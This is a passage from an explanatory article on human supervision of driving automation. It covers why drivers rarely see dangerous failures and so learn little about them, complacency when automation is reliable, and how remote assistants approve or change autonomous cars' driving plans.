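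Drivers are also much less able to learn the automation's failure rate from experience. A supervisor at the shelf saw several crashes in an hour. In the Porsche study, people corrected wrong map or sensor information about once every 14 minutes, which is often enough to learn from. Dangerous failures are much rarer. If a car failed dangerously once in 50,000 kilometres, someone who drives 15,000 kilometres a year would wait more than three years on average to see one. Hour-long experiments can't show how trust and attention change over years, though the research on complacency suggests that people watch less closely when automation is consistently reliable.

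Remote assistants come closest to taking over when they change the car's plan instead of approving it. They might approve a bad plan if they trust the car too much, or replace a good one if they trust it too little. Researchers could test whether these mistakes depend on the difficulty of the situation if they knew which plans assistants changed and what happened next. Markey asked each company what proportion of its remote sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan, but none gave a figure.
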